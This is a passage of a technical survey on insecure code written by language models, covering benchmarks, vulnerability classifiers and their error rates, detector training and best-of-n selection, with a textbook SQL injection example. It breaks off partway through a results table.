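# Making Code Written by Language Models More Secure: Rejection Sampling, Vulnerability Classifiers, Fine-Tuning and Preference Optimisation

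## Why generated code is insecure, how this is measured and where one can intervene

Language models can write programs from plain-language descriptions. Programmers use them to complete single functions, and coding agents (models with tools for reading and editing files and running commands) build whole features with little supervision. The resulting code usually works but often contains vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker can use to make a program do something its owner does not want, such as disclosing other people's records or running the attacker's commands. Researchers have tried to reduce these flaws by instructing the model, steering it while it writes, discarding insecure programs and training the model on secure ones.

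### How weaknesses get into the code

A language model writes from left to right in tokens, short pieces of text such as a word, a bracket or a few letters. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the request and everything written so far. A sampling procedure picks one token and appends it, and the step repeats. For a request *x* and a program *y* of *T* tokens, the probability of the whole program is the product of these steps:

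P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

Training sets these probabilities. In pretraining, the first stage, the model processes large amounts of text, including public code, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make the token that actually came next more probable. This favours common practice, good or bad. If 30% of public programs handle some situation unsafely, a model that fits those programs well will give the unsafe continuation a probability of about 30%. Developers then train the model further, and for code they often reward programs that pass tests, which check that ordinary inputs give the right result. A safe and an unsafe program that both pass earn the same reward, so this stage does not favour the safe one.

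The request seldom helps. A developer can ask for a database query without specifying how the code should build it, an example from *Assessing the Security of Using LLMs for Coding*, and the choice then falls to the model. Both of these Python functions satisfy such a request:

```python
# Insecure: joins the user's text into the query
def find_user(db, name):
    query = "SELECT id, email FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
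    return db.execute(query).fetchall()

# Secure: sends the user's text separately from the query
def find_user(db, name):
    query = "SELECT id, email FROM users WHERE name = ?"
    return db.execute(query, (name,)).fetchall()
```

Both functions return Alice's record for the input `alice`. If an attacker enters `' OR '1'='1` instead, the first function sends the database the condition `name = '' OR '1'='1'`, which is true of every row, so the database returns the whole table. This weakness is called SQL injection. The second function passes the same input as a plain value, so the database looks for a user with that name and finds none. The two functions are identical up to `name = `, where the first continues with a quotation mark and the second with a question mark, and this one token determines how the rest of the code is written and whether it is vulnerable.

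Current agents still make different choices at such points. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, asked six of them to rebuild a Java service that attaches storage devices by running a system command. Four supplied the command's arguments as a list, but two joined them into a string for the system shell, so a malicious stored path could run a second command. All six programs passed the same functional tests.

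The surrounding code also affects whether a model chooses the secure option. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) examined tasks in which a program reads YAML, a common format for configuration files. The Python prompt imported an unsafe loader, most models used it, and 80% of the working programs were insecure. None of the working programs were insecure in JavaScript, where the YAML loader is safe by default. Models can also reproduce insecure code from memory. Security experts who audited 120 failed attempts for Wu and colleagues found agents reproducing the original project's code, including its published vulnerability. Cleaner training data may help. Veracode, a company that sells security testing, reports in its *October 2025 GenAI Code Security Report Update* (2025) that newer models avoid SQL injection slightly more often, perhaps because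 fewer examples of it remain in the training data. The newer models had not improved on the other weaknesses Veracode tested.

### Terms and ways of counting

MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of software weakness. Each type has a number, such as CWE-89 for SQL injection. A vulnerability is an instance of one of these weaknesses in a particular program.

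A static analyser looks for weaknesses in source code without running it, usually by matching the code against rules. Researchers in this field most often use CodeQL, Semgrep and Bandit. These analysers are fast and need little computing power, but they miss some flaws and flag some safe code. Tests run the program. A functional test checks that the program does its task, for instance that `find_user` returns Alice. A security test carries out an attack and checks that the attack fails, for instance by entering the malicious name above and confirming that no records come back.

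The main measure of success is the combined rate, the share of tasks for which the generated program is both functional and secure. The need for it becomes clear from an invented model that has written 100 programs:

| | Passes security tests | Fails security tests |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes functional tests** | 25 | 50 |
| **Fails functional tests** | 15 | 10 |

In this example, 75 of the 100 programs work, 40 are secure and 25 are both. Suppose a safeguard replaces each of the 50 working but insecure programs with an empty function. An empty function runs no query and opens no file, so every attack on it fails. The security rate rises from 40% to 90%, but the number of working programs drops from 75 to 25, and the share that both work and are secure stays at 25%. An evaluation that measured only security would record a large improvement and miss the loss of working programs.

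Evaluations must test function and security on the same program. Peng, Cui and colleagues (2025) point out in *CWEval* that the usual functional tasks are algorithmic exercises with little bearing on security. If function and security are tested on separate sets of tasks, a model that has learned to avoid file handling or database access can therefore score well on both and still be useless where security matters.

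Two related quantities recur in the literature. The functionality-security gap is the share of programs that work minus the share that work and are secure, or 50 points in the table. The conditional vulnerability rate is the share of working programs that are insecure, here 50 out of 75, or 67%. Some researchers also allow several attempts per task. If a model writes *n* programs for a task and *c* of them are both functional and secure, the chance that a random selection of *k* includes at least one good program is

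func-sec@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

averaged over all tasks, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With *k* = 1 this reduces to *c*/*n*, the combined rate. The names vary confusingly. The combined rate is "func-sec@1" in CWEval and "sec_pass@1" in BaxBench. "SecPass" means the combined rate in SusVibes but security alone in the Last Secure Code Benchmark.

### The benchmarks

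CWEval consists of 119 short tasks in five languages, covering 31 CWEs. Each task has functional and security tests, one secure reference solution and at least one insecure one. These show that a programmer can remove the flaw without losing functionality. SecCodePLT also works at the level of single functions but is larger. Wu and colleagues count 1,345 Python tasks in it and note that a language model judges some of the weaknesses, while executable tests check the others.

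*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) tests models on writing complete web backends, the server-side part of a web application. It combines 28 scenarios with 14 programming frameworks to give 392 tasks, and experts wrote the attacks that each backend must withstand. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents SusVibes, which tests agents on existing projects averaging 236,000 lines of code. It uses 186 features that human developers first wrote with a vulnerability and later repaired. Each feature is removed from its project, and an agent must write it again.

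*RiskyPy*, the newest of the group, is designed for research on small models. Chenail-Larcher, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) generated Python tasks automatically and kept 101 that a three-billion-parameter model could solve and for which GPT-4o mini wrote code that Bandit or Semgrep flagged. Instead of executable tests, it uses a language model to check whether code works and the same two analysers to check whether it is secure.

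### How often current models write insecure code

The most frequently quoted figure dates from 2021, when Pearce and colleagues found that about 40% of the programs written by GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, were vulnerable in situations chosen for their security risk. Models have changed a great deal since then, and in October 2026 Santos de Moura and colleagues published the broadest study of the trend. They used new and existing CWEval results for 32 models from seven families, following each family through three successive versions. They drew 100 programs per task, 380,800 in all, using prompts that did not mention security.

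In every family, the newest flagship had a higher combined rate than the first. This corrects Cannavale and colleagues, who concluded from an earlier study of GPT, Claude Sonnet and Llama that models become smarter but not safer. However, no family closed the gap, which among the newest flagships ranged from 13 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The gap alone can hide an improvement. From Google's first flagship to its newest, the share of working programs rose from 69% to 94% and the combined rate rose by about as much, so the gap barely moved. Yet the insecure share of working programs fell from roughly 45% to 30%, which is a real improvement for someone who only uses code that works.

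Progress is also uneven across weaknesses. Nearly all models write code that fails to remove line breaks from text before adding it to logs (CWE-117) or web response headers (CWE-113), although the fix takes a single step. Some newer models do worse than older ones on particular weaknesses. Flagship models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek replaced a plain text search with a more general pattern search that an attacker can use to exhaust the computer's resources (CWE-400). Several CWEs are tested by only one or two tasks, so these details are weaker evidence than the overall trend.

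CWEval's tasks are small and self-contained, and results on larger tasks are much worse. For the Last Secure Code Benchmark, Wu and colleagues took 150 real vulnerabilities in seven languages and made three tasks from each: fill in the affected function, rewrite the affected file, or rebuild a larger part of the project. Six frontier agents each attempted all 450 tasks without network access, from specifications that did not mention security. They produced working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks, but code that was both working and secure for only 16.4% to 25.1%. Claude Fable 5 had the highest rate of working and secure code. In the four cells of the earlier table, its results were 113 tasks working and secure, 297 working but insecure, 39 neither, and 1 secure but not working. The last cell is almost empty by design, because the researchers kept only tasks on which an agent that changes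 nothing fails both the functional and the security tests.

The best agent secured all three versions of a vulnerability in only 12% of cases, and 252 of the 450 tasks were not secured by any agent. The comparison may not be fully independent, because several of the researchers work on Alibaba's Qwen models. Qwen3.8-Max also helped write the tests and specifications before being tested itself, though it finished in the middle of the field.

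A third test had similar results. In July 2026, the researcher Ilya Kabanov gave 200 tasks from SusVibes and CyberSecEval, an older benchmark of short snippets, to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported that the models solved 83% to 95% of the tasks, and that 24% to 36% of the answers were both functional and secure. The security company Checkmarx paid for the work but had no control over its design or conclusions. Its page for the study, *The Weather Report*, gives 24% to 36% as the share of working code that was secure. That reading would make the combined rate a few points lower, and it fits slightly better with Lagonsin's remark that two-thirds to three-quarters of working outputs were insecure.

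Security vendors also publish their own measurements. Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, which extends SusVibes to 2026 agents, reports best scores of 84.9% for functionality and 24% for security. Veracode's *GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) found that models produced code with a known vulnerability in about 44% of tasks overall, nearly the same share as when Veracode began the series. Both companies profit from concern about insecure code, though their numbers are no more alarming than the academic ones.

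| Study and models | Working | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|
| Santos de Moura and colleagues: Gemini 3.1 Pro on CWEval | 94% | about 66% |
| Vero and colleagues: best of 11 early-2025 models on BaxBench | 60% | 35% |
| Zhao and colleagues: 12 agent set-ups of 2025 on SusVibes | 13–57% | 4–13% |
| Lagonsin, on Kabanov's test of four 2026 models | 83–95% | 24–36% |
| Wu and colleagues: six 2026 agents | 74–91% | 16–25% |
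| Chenail-Larcher and colleagues: two small models on RiskyPy | 57–72% | 2–3% (by Bandit) |

### Why the rates differ so much

Differences between models explain only part of this spread. GPT-5.6 Sol appears in two of the studies, with a gap of 13 points on CWEval and 64 on the Last Secure Code Benchmark. Most of that difference must come from the tasks.

The measured rates of insecure code depend heavily on how researchers choose the tasks. Peng and colleagues wrote CWEval's tasks to be clear and easy, so that a failure would reveal a security problem rather than a misunderstanding. SusVibes and the Last Secure Code Benchmark start from places where human programmers have already made mistakes, and Wu and colleagues then preferred the vulnerabilities whose repairs touched the most code in the largest projects. RiskyPy deliberately selects tasks that tend to produce insecure code. Bandit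 flagged nothing in 2.7% of the working programs that Seed-Coder-8B, one of RiskyPy's two test models, wrote for the tasks that were kept, compared with 30.6% for tasks that had been dropped as too hard for small models. These rates therefore don't estimate how much of the world's generated code is vulnerable, but they are useful for comparing models and methods on the same tasks.

Benchmark scores also depend on which weaknesses are tested. On the Last Secure Code Benchmark, agents wrote working and secure code in 34% of attempts where the danger was a memory error, which a local check can prevent. The rate was 2% where a server had to refuse to fetch certain addresses, and below 1% where it had to withhold certain data. The last two defences depend on a policy that the specification never states. Benchmarks also differ in strictness. A BaxBench backend must resist attacks on 3.3 CWEs on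 average, whereas most other benchmarks target one per task.

GPT-5.6 Sol secured 20% of the tasks when it filled in a function and 31% when it rebuilt a larger part of the same project, so the length of generated code alone is a poor explanation for its insecurity. Wu and colleagues suggest that existing code around a gap leads the model to restore the original, vulnerable design.

### Where one can intervene

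Every method for making generated code safer acts at one of four points, and the access it needs limits who can use it. Customers of most commercial models have black-box access, which covers only the model's inputs and outputs. White-box access includes the weights, token probabilities or activations (the intermediate values the model computes to produce each token).

| Point | What changes | Typical methods | Access |
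|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The text that the model receives | Security instructions; findings from a static analyser on a first draft | Black-box |
| Decoding | The choice of each token | Altering token probabilities; altering activations | White-box |
| Finished output | Which program reaches the user | Rejection sampling; best-of-*n* | Black-box, plus a way to judge programs |
| Weights | The model itself | Supervised fine-tuning; preference optimisation; reinforcement learning | The weights or a provider's training service, plus training data or a reward |

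The database query shows how these interventions differ. An instruction to write secure code changes *x* in P(y | x) to try to make the question mark more probable than the quotation mark. A decoding method leaves the request unchanged and directly raises the probability of the question mark as the model generates that token. Selection leaves the probabilities unchanged too, but the model writes several versions, and a static analyser, a set of tests or another model discards those that join strings. This works only if at least one version is secure, and on some tasks a model makes the same mistake every time. Training changes the probabilities for all later requests, including those that don't mention security, but it risks disturbing the model's other abilities.

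## Vulnerability classifiers and how far they can be trusted

Discarding insecure programs requires a way to recognise them, and so does most training on secure code. A vulnerability classifier labels a program as secure or insecure, or gives a score for how likely it is to be insecure. Two numbers describe its errors. Recall is the share of insecure programs it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of secure programs it flags. Many studies also give precision, the share of flagged programs that are insecure.

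### How each kind works

The SQL injection from the previous section can also be spread over two functions of a web application:

```python
def build_query(name):
    return "SELECT id, email FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'"

@app.get("/user")
def user():
    query = build_query(request.args["name"])
    return db.execute(query).fetchall()
```

**Pattern rules.** Bandit parses a Python program into a syntax tree and runs small checks on it, while Semgrep compares the code with rules that themselves look like code, as Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) explain in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*. A rule for SQL injection might look for text that starts with an SQL command and is joined to a variable. It would match the second line here. It would also raise a false alarm if the variable held a fixed table name that no attacker could change, and it would miss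 a query assembled in a way the rule's author did not foresee.

**Data-flow analysis.** *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) describes how CodeQL turns source code into a database that includes graphs of how data moves through the program, then runs queries on it. A typical query lists sources, where untrusted data enters, and sinks, where such data can do harm, and searches for a path from a source to a sink with no step that makes the data safe. Here the path runs from `request.args` through `name` and `query` to `db.execute`, so CodeQL can find a flaw that spans several lines. It does not flag a fixed table name, because the name does not come from a source.

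The method depends on its lists of sources and sinks. If someone submits the earlier `find_user` function on its own, `name` is just a parameter, and a query that starts from web requests finds nothing. This may explain part of CodeQL's poor record on benchmarks made of short, isolated functions. Coverage also differs between tools. When *PurpCode* (2025) compared tools on generated code, CodeQL detected 4 of the 25 weaknesses that MITRE ranks as most dangerous, and Amazon's analyser CodeGuru detected 11.

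A classifier can be trained on functions labelled "vulnerable" or "safe". It computes a score *s* between 0 and 1 for each function, and training lowers −log *s* for the vulnerable ones and −log(1 − *s*) for the safe ones. The user picks a threshold and flags every function that scores above it. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false-positive rate. Nobody has to write rules, but the model can learn accidental features of the dataset, such as the style of the projects its vulnerable functions came from.

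A general language model can read the two functions along with the request, report that they contain CWE-89 and explain why. Unlike a rule, it can take the program's purpose into account, but it can also make things up.

**Reasoning models trained to detect flaws** write out an analysis before giving a verdict. For this example, a good analysis would follow `name` from the web request to the database and describe what a quotation mark in it would do.

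### What a filter leaves behind

Suppose a share *p* of a model's programs is insecure, and a filter with recall *r* and false-positive rate *f* discards everything it flags. Of all programs, it wrongly accepts a share p(1 − r) and rightly accepts a share (1 − p)(1 − f). The insecure share of the accepted programs is therefore

p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

If 300 of 1,000 programs are insecure, a filter with 80% recall and a 12% false-positive rate accepts 60 of the insecure programs and 616 of the 700 secure ones, so 60 of the 676 accepted programs (8.9%) are insecure. With 15% recall and the same false-positive rate, 255 of the 871 accepted programs (29.3%) are insecure. That is less than one percentage point below the original 30%, and the filter discards 129 programs, 84 of them secure, to achieve it.

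Dividing the insecure accepted programs by the secure ones gives a simpler form:

odds of insecurity after filtering = p / (1 − p) × (1 − r) / (1 − f).

A filter helps only if its recall exceeds its false-positive rate. When the two are equal, it does no better than discarding programs at random, and when recall is lower, the accepted programs are more likely to be vulnerable than the original ones. The formula describes a single pass over a fixed mix of programs. The classifier's errors matter more when a system searches many drafts for one that passes or uses the verdict as a training reward, because both favour the programs it wrongly accepts. In products, false alarms also lead developers to ignore the warnings.

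### Comparing verdicts with human inspection

Researchers often treat an analyser's verdict as correct, so its errors enter their results unnoticed. Dai, Xu and Tao (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, ran three analysers on the same generated programs. CodeQL rated 99% of them secure, Bandit 75% and Bearer, another rule-based tool, 65%.

To check which tools were right, the researchers inspected by hand a sample of 44 programs written by a version of Mistral-7B fine-tuned for security. Their published results add up to 42 programs, of which 21 were insecure. Bearer missed 12 of these, Bandit 18 and CodeQL 19. Two language models instead flagged too many programs. Qwen2.5-72B flagged 38 of the 42, and Llama 3.3-70B flagged all of them. Qwen reported that one program leaked secrets through its logs, although the program did no logging.

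The sample is small, and some of its labels are debatable. In one program that CodeQL did not flag, the task was to run a backup script chosen by the caller, and the program passed the script to the system shell. Dai and colleagues count this as command injection because nothing checks the script's contents. But the task required running that script, so whether this is a vulnerability depends on who can choose the script.

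A larger study had similar results. Firouzi and Ghafari (2026), in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, had reviewers label 1,080 programs by GPT-4o for the one weakness each task was designed to provoke. The reviewers judged 39% insecure. CodeQL had 34% recall and 67% precision, and Semgrep had 54% recall and 52% precision. These figures imply false-positive rates of about 11% for CodeQL and 32% for Semgrep. The table applies the filter formula to both studies, assuming that 30% of programs are insecure before filtering.

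| Classifier | Recall | False-positive rate | Programs accepted | Insecure among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL (Dai and colleagues) | 10% | 0% | 97% | 28% |
| Bandit (Dai and colleagues) | 14% | 10% | 89% | 29% |
| Bearer (Dai and colleagues) | 43% | 29% | 67% | 26% |
| Qwen2.5-72B (Dai and colleagues) | 95% | 86% | 11% | 13% |
| Llama 3.3-70B (Dai and colleagues) | 100% | 100% | 0% | none accepted |
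| CodeQL (Firouzi and Ghafari) | 34% | 11% | 82% | 24% |
| Semgrep (Firouzi and Ghafari) | 54% | 32% | 61% | 22% |

None of the analysers brings the insecure share below 22%. Qwen2.5-72B does, but only by discarding 86% of the secure programs.

Published scores can hide this tendency to flag everything. Mou, Deng and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Can You Really Trust Code Copilots?* that most of the 20 language models they tested identify vulnerable code well, but about 90% of their test programs were vulnerable. A classifier that flags every program would get an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 94.6% on that set. Two small models with 100% recall got exactly that score, level with GPT-4o and above Claude 3 Sonnet.

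Mou and colleagues also trained their own classifier, VC-Judge, from Llama 3 8B. It has the narrower task of checking whether a program contains one named weakness. It agreed with human experts on 74% to 78% of programs, compared with 72% to 76% for GPT-4 Turbo and 56% to 71% for CodeQL. VC-Judge's training data included 216 annotated programs from the same benchmark, which may explain its small lead over GPT-4 Turbo.

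### Comparing verdicts with tests and attacks

Running the program avoids some of these disputes. Lunghi and colleagues took programs that worked and compared the flags of Semgrep and Bandit with an independent measure of security on three Python benchmarks. For SecEvalPlus, which has 140 tasks, they used security tests, for BaxBench attacks on the running server, and for RiskyPy a language model's judgement of whether a program was exploitable. These are the results for the strongest of their three models, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, with a last column calculated from the others:

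| Benchmark | Insecure | Flagged | Recall | Precision | Insecure among unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus | 62% | 4% | 4% | 75% | 61% |
| BaxBench | 41% | 34% | 32% | 39% | 42% |
| RiskyPy | 45% | 90% | 94% | 48% | 27% |

On SecEvalPlus the analysers found 4% to 6% of the insecure programs, depending on the model that wrote them, so filtering out the programs they flagged would have changed almost nothing. On BaxBench filtering would have slightly increased the share of insecure programs, because recall was below the false-positive rate of 36%. The most common warning on BaxBench was about servers that accept connections from any network address, which the task specification requires.

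RiskyPy's tasks were chosen because analysers flag their solutions, so high recall on them is expected. Lunghi and colleagues stress that precision barely exceeded the share of all programs that were insecure, and conclude that the flags provide little information. That is mostly right, but any tool that flags 90% of programs must have precision close to that share. The programs it did not flag were insecure less often (6 of 22), but keeping only those would discard 86% of the secure programs.

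People disagree about what counts as insecure code. Two experienced engineers labelled 50 RiskyPy programs for this study and agreed on only 33, mainly because one was stricter. The language model used as judge agreed with each of them slightly more often than they agreed with each other. By contrast, the reviewers in Firouzi and Ghafari's study agreed almost perfectly when they only had to look for one named weakness. A classifier that checks for one specific weakness has a better-defined task, but it misses every other flaw in the program.

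### Training a reasoning model to find flaws

Untrained models flag too much or too little, so researchers have tried training them to detect vulnerabilities. Li, Yu and Wang (2026), in *From SFT to RL*, compared the main training methods on one small model, Qwen3-4B. They collected about 19,500 samples of C and C++ code, in pairs of a vulnerable function and its repaired version, along with the definitions the function depends on. A model gets credit for a pair only if it identifies the actual flaw in the first version and does not report it in the second. Before this training, Qwen3-4B got credit for 7.5% of pairs.

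The first stage was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. A stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote eight analyses of every sample, and a third model kept those whose explanation matched the public record of the vulnerability. Training on them raised the score to 15.0%. Earlier projects had instead given the stronger model the correct answer and asked it to write a justification. This yields an analysis for every sample, but the model trained on these justifications reported vulnerabilities that were not in the code, apparently because the justifications relied on information it was not given. Training on the filtered analyses gave a score about three times as high as training on the justifications.

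The second stage used preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. The best-known method, DPO, reached 16.9%.

Reinforcement learning, applied after SFT in place of DPO, did best. In the version they used, GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to the same question and a judge gives each a reward *R*. The advantage of answer *i* is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards,

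and training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. This raised the score to 21.1%. When every answer in a group earns the same reward, all advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from it. Leaving out pairs that the model always or never solved would therefore seem sensible, but it lowered the score from 18.8% to 16.0% in a comparison of data choices. So many pairs were hard that the filter removed too much of the training data.

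The amount of SFT also affects how well the next stage works. DPO kept improving with more SFT beforehand, up to five passes through the data. GRPO did worse after five passes of SFT than after three, because the model's answers had become too similar for GRPO to find better ones.

The choice of reward mattered at least as much as the method. When Li and colleagues rewarded correct yes-or-no answers, the model became worse than before reinforcement learning, because lucky guesses received the same reward as sound analysis. When they rewarded naming the right type of weakness, the model learned to call nearly everything safe. Training worked when a judge compared the model's explanation with the known cause. The best reward combined separate scores for the type of weakness (weighted 0.4), its location (0.2) and the explanation (0.4).

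The final model nearly matched the far larger DeepSeek-R1, at 21.6%, but failed on almost four pairs in five, usually by finding the flaw in neither version. Its results imply a recall of 26% and a false-positive rate of 10%, so by the filter formula it would lower an insecure share of 30% to only 26%. The real reduction may be even smaller, because reports of other flaws in repaired code did not count as false alarms.

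The strongest current systems can do better than these figures. OpenAI has reported that one run of a model specialised in security confirmed and patched 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, at about $1,280 each. Such systems can run code to test whether a suspected vulnerability is real, but doing this for every draft of every function is too slow and expensive.

### Telling a flaw from its repair

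*Look Here, Then Decide* (De Wachter, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) studies low-compute classifiers. Its main model, Intern-Decision-4B, reads a function once and returns a score without writing any text. The paper measures the model by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen vulnerable function scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

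The model reached 0.73 when distinguishing vulnerable functions from unrelated safe ones, but only 0.56 when distinguishing them from their own repaired versions. Six other small models ranged from 0.50 to 0.62 on this second test. In one pair, from the data-handling library cJSON, the repair only replaces `pointer[0]` with `pointer[position]` in a loop condition. The model scored the vulnerable version 0.307 and the safe one 0.294. It scored the vulnerable version higher in only 30 of the 71 C and C++ pairs, and gave both versions the same score in 16.

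The second test is closer to what selection requires. Programs written for the same request tend to be similar, and the secure one can differ from the rest by a single token, as with the two versions of `find_user`. A classifier that mainly recognises risky topics, such as database access or memory handling, will give them all about the same score.

The same threshold also produced very different results across models. At 0.5, Intern-Decision-4B found 15% of vulnerable functions and wrongly flagged 6% of unrelated safe ones, while another model flagged 84% of the safe functions and a third flagged nothing. De Wachter and colleagues therefore used the scores only to decide which functions to examine first. On 75 known vulnerabilities, this ranking placed the flawed function among the first 25 candidates in 16 cases, compared with about 11 for a random order. The improvement is useful for a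 team with limited time, but too small to justify accepting a program without further checks.

### Errors in the training labels

Part of the difficulty is the data. Most datasets are built from commits (recorded changes to a project) that fixed a vulnerability, with the code before the change labelled vulnerable and the code after it labelled secure. *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025) points out that such commits often include unrelated work, such as reorganised code or new tests. If a commit repairs one function and tidies up four others, a carelessly built dataset labels the old versions of all five as vulnerable.

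Most labelling errors seem to arise when a commit's label is applied to individual functions. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Code Language Models for Security Patch Detection* (2026) reports a manual check in which labels for whole commits were more than 90% accurate when the fix had an entry in CVE, the public register of known vulnerabilities. But when Risse and colleagues examined 100 functions labelled vulnerable from each of three popular datasets, they found real vulnerabilities in only 39, 47 and 65 of them.

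Zhang and Chen (2026), in *VulValidate*, checked vulnerability labels by running the code. They had AI agents rebuild old versions of the software, attack the labelled function and repeat the attack on the repaired version. Of 35,849 functions labelled vulnerable in three datasets, the agents confirmed the label for 57% and rejected it for 19%. Nearly all the rest remained undecided, because a failed attack does not prove that a function is safe. Human reviewers who did not know the agents' decisions agreed with at least 90% of the decisions sampled.

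The label errors had also inflated the scores of existing classifiers. When Zhang and Chen tested five trained detectors against the corrected labels, every F1 score fell, by 4 to 27 points on one dataset and 5 to 9 on another. Retraining on corrected labels improved four of the five on each dataset.

Newer datasets try to limit the problem from the start. CleanVul uses a language model to score from 0 to 4 how likely each change is to be the actual fix. VulSpot, presented in *Beyond the Diff* (2026), grades its labels by how clearly the commit or the CVE entry points to one function. It also records where each safe example came from. A repaired function differs from its vulnerable version by a median of only two statements, whereas an untouched function from the same file may be quite different and so easy to tell apart. A classifier tested mostly on untouched functions will therefore look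 more accurate than it is.

### Missing checks

Many vulnerabilities consist of something the programmer left out. This function is safe from SQL injection:

```python
def delete_invoice(db, user, invoice_id):
    db.execute("DELETE FROM invoices WHERE id = ?", (invoice_id,))
```

A function that deletes an invoice by number but never checks that the invoice belongs to the user lets anyone who can call it delete other people's invoices. No single line is wrong, so a pattern rule has nothing to match. Data-flow analysis doesn't help much either, because the function is supposed to pass an invoice number to the database. Lunghi and colleagues attribute the analysers' low recall on SecEvalPlus largely to vulnerabilities of this kind.

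An omission is easier to find when the missing check is always required. One test case in Li and colleagues' study is a driver that allocates memory and uses the result without checking whether the allocation succeeded. Every such call needs that check, so an analyser can have a rule for it, and a reasoning model can work out what happens if memory runs out. The version trained with three passes of SFT before reinforcement learning did so, while the version with five passes missed the flaw. In the invoice example, security depends on who may delete what. If neither the request nor the surrounding code specifies this, no classifier can tell from the function whether it is secure.

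### Whether models know when their own code is insecure

The cheapest classifier would be the model that wrote the program. Its confidence would be useful if it were calibrated, meaning that among programs it calls 80% likely to be secure, about 80% are. Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, tested this with GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Next. The models wrote 36,000 programs for 100 Python tasks and then estimated the probability that each was secure. To measure calibration, the researchers sorted the estimates into ten bins and computed the expected calibration error,

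ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where *n_b* of the *N* programs fall into bin *b*, accuracy is the share of them that were secure and confidence is the average estimate. Zero is perfect. The errors were 0.25 for Gemini, 0.41 for Qwen and 0.46 for GPT-4o-mini, nearly all from overconfidence. Between 18% and 38% of all programs were insecure although the model had put the chance of security at 80% or more.

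The probabilities that GPT-4o-mini and Gemini assigned to their own tokens were a worse guide, with an error of about 0.8. This is expected, since a model gives a common line of code a high probability even when the line is unsafe.

The study probably exaggerates the models' overconfidence about security. The models were told to assume that each program would pass the functional tests, but the study counted a program as secure only if it did pass them. A program that failed the tests but had no vulnerability therefore counted against the models. All three models are also weaker than current ones.

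The estimates were much less reliable on larger tasks. When the models had to patch known vulnerabilities in real projects, the share of confident but wrong verdicts rose to between 70% and 83%. Mou and colleagues found a related weakness in GPT-4o. It flagged nearly all the vulnerable programs in their general test but only 63% of the vulnerable programs it had written itself.

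## Rejection sampling and choosing the best of several programs

A language model usually writes a different program each time it receives the same request. A developer can therefore generate several, check them and keep a good one. The chance of success is a product of two factors:

P(good program returned) = P(at least one is good) × P(a good one is chosen | at least one is good).

More samples can raise the first factor. The second depends on the classifier and can fall as the number of samples grows.

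### The two procedures

Rejection sampling checks programs one at a time and stops at the first that passes:

```text
repeat up to n times:
    draw a program from the model
    if it passes the functional tests and the classifier accepts it:
        return it
apply the fallback
```

Best-of-*n* draws all the programs first and then compares them:

```text
draw n programs from the model
keep those that pass the functional tests
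if none are left:
    apply the fallback
return the remaining program with the lowest insecurity score
```

The functional tests come first because a security score alone would favour programs that do very little, such as the empty function in the first section. Rejection sampling takes less compute than best-of-*n*. If two thirds of programs pass, it generates about 1.5 programs on average, while best-of-5 always generates five. But rejection sampling needs a threshold for what to accept, whereas best-of-*n* only needs the classifier to rank programs for the same request correctly.

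The choice of fallback depends on how much risk is acceptable. The system can return nothing and report the failure, return the least suspicious program with a warning, or ask the model for a repair. *SYNTHFIX* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses another rule in a system that repairs faulty code. One of the system's 16 candidates is the greedy answer, which the model produces by taking the most probable token at every step. The system discards candidates that fail the available checks, such as compilation, public tests or a Semgrep scan, and scores the rest. It returns the best one if it scores higher than the greedy answer, and otherwise returns the greedy answer.

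On 389 faulty C programs, a small model's greedy answers fixed 50, a random pick from the candidates fixed 41, and this rule fixed 66. At least one candidate was correct for 86 programs, so better selection could have fixed another 20. The rule guarantees only that the score does not get worse, so a worse program can still replace the greedy one if the score is wrong. The evidence on security is weak because it comes from only 16 examples, and Semgrep both guided the selection and measured its success.

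### When every sample has the same flaw

Suppose 30% of a model's programs are insecure. If the samples were independent, the chance that all five programs sampled for a request are insecure would be 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, so almost every request would produce at least one secure program.

The same 30% average can also arise if the model always writes insecure code for a quarter of tasks and does so 6.7% of the time for the rest, since 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.067 = 0.30. But now all five samples are insecure for just over 25% of tasks, and drawing more samples would not help with the quarter for which the model's code is always insecure.

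Real models are closer to the second case. Al Mamun and Uddin (2026), in *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation*, drew five programs for each CWEval task from five models, with prompts that did not mention security. The table shows the share of tasks for which at least one of the five programs both worked and was secure, next to the share expected if the samples were independent.

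| Model | One sample | Five, if independent | Five, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 49.9% | 97% | 63.9% |
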